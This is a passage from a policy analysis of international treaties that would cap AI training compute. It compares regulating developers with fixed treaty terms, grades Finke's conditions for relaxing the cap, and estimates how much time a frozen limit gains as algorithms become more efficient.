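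Developers would object to an uncertain standard that they could fail after paying for the training run, and MIRI considers any test of a finished model too late. The second trigger is still useful if the compute limit remains in force, because models below that limit would otherwise not be checked at all.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies with large AI budgets would cover inference as well as training, without assigning compute to a particular model or stage. Ord adds that rules for the whole company could require a developer to disclose how capable its best model has become. Outsiders may not know this if the developer keeps training new models on the output of its own reasoning models without releasing them.

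The approach covers fewer of the people other than the developer who can make a model dangerous. Ansari distinguishes the developer from the company that runs the model, the user who gives it tasks and anyone who later modifies it. When a developer releases a model for download, these may be different people in different countries. A spending threshold would also have to fall as methods improved, or a small company with an efficient method could escape it. Large companies could complain that the rules burdened their harmless projects. In a treaty, this approach would require each government to supervise its own companies, and rival governments would have less to measure than under a compute limit.

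### Fixed terms and conditions for ending

A treaty could also expire unless the parties renewed it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse. Any party could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

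Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, based the notice period on the risk of a country outside the treaty obtaining enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that set out the conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and its restrictions would end. He graded the options for an AI treaty by how well they track the real risk, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave governments and whether earlier treaties had used them successfully:

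| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

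Progress in safety is the only condition with high accuracy, but the parties would need a way to recognise it. Finke describes a test of an AI system's safeguards in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to obtain harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the system opened to a wider group, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limit too soon.

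Scher and colleagues suggest a combination of conditions for lifting the ban, including a record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) over several years, expert agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They expect that meeting these conditions could take decades, and they would object to a fixed end date that came sooner. Finke acknowledges that developers might spend the final years of a fixed term preparing to expand as soon as it ended. Some people want certain kinds of AI never to be built, so they would reject any condition for lifting the ban.

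As Finke accepts, the limit still weakens during a fixed term. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the fifth year would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Renewing the treaty with the same limit would let capability keep growing, so the parties would need to agree to a lower limit at each renewal just to preserve the original level of capability.

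### Whether a weakening limit is worth having

Defenders of a simple limit can accept that it weakens and still argue that it buys time. Without a treaty, developers increase their training compute as well as their efficiency. Suppose they would otherwise increase it fourfold a year, as they were doing when Heim and Koessler wrote, and that a catastrophic model needs 1,000 times the effective compute of a run at the limit today. If the largest runs start at the limit, a treaty that freezes it gains the following time:

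| Efficiency gain per year | Years to the dangerous level without a limit | Years with a fixed limit | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5 months |

A limit would gain more time for new models if it were set well below the largest existing runs, as MIRI's is, or if the best new methods work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. It would gain less if developers were already slowing the growth of training compute and relying on inference. Ord does not think inference makes compute thresholds useless, because the largest models benefit from it too and are still likely to be the most capable.

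Three and a half years would be enough to set up the inspections and the organisation that Finke proposes. Scher and colleagues agree that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be long enough. Five months would achieve little, since governments might need longer just to ratify a treaty. The case for a fixed limit therefore depends heavily on which efficiency estimate is most accurate.

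Critics of a falling limit object that governments would have to ask for new sacrifices every year with no visible improvement to show for them, because each reduction would only keep AI capability where it was. Tighter cuts under the ozone treaty led to a healthier ozone layer, and companies had substitutes to sell. Critics also note that an AI limit would first affect a few large companies, then universities, small firms and eventually owners of gaming computers. Scher and colleagues themselves say that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. They offer this as a reason to restrict research, but people who oppose surveillance of their computers may also oppose surveillance of scientists.

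The ozone treaty suggests that governments will accept repeated tightening when it works, but it gives little guidance for limits that would eventually apply to computers in people's homes. Drafters could make that less likely by writing a floor into the schedule, below which the limit could not fall without a new treaty. One way to choose the floor is to use Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking points. If governments can reliably find only sites above 10 megawatts, for example, the floor could be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI would reject that figure because it is 30 times MIRI's proposed ceiling. A limit that high might also permit the models MIRI most wants to prevent. A lower floor would allow a limit that covers more of those models, but governments would have to enforce that limit at sites they could not reliably find.
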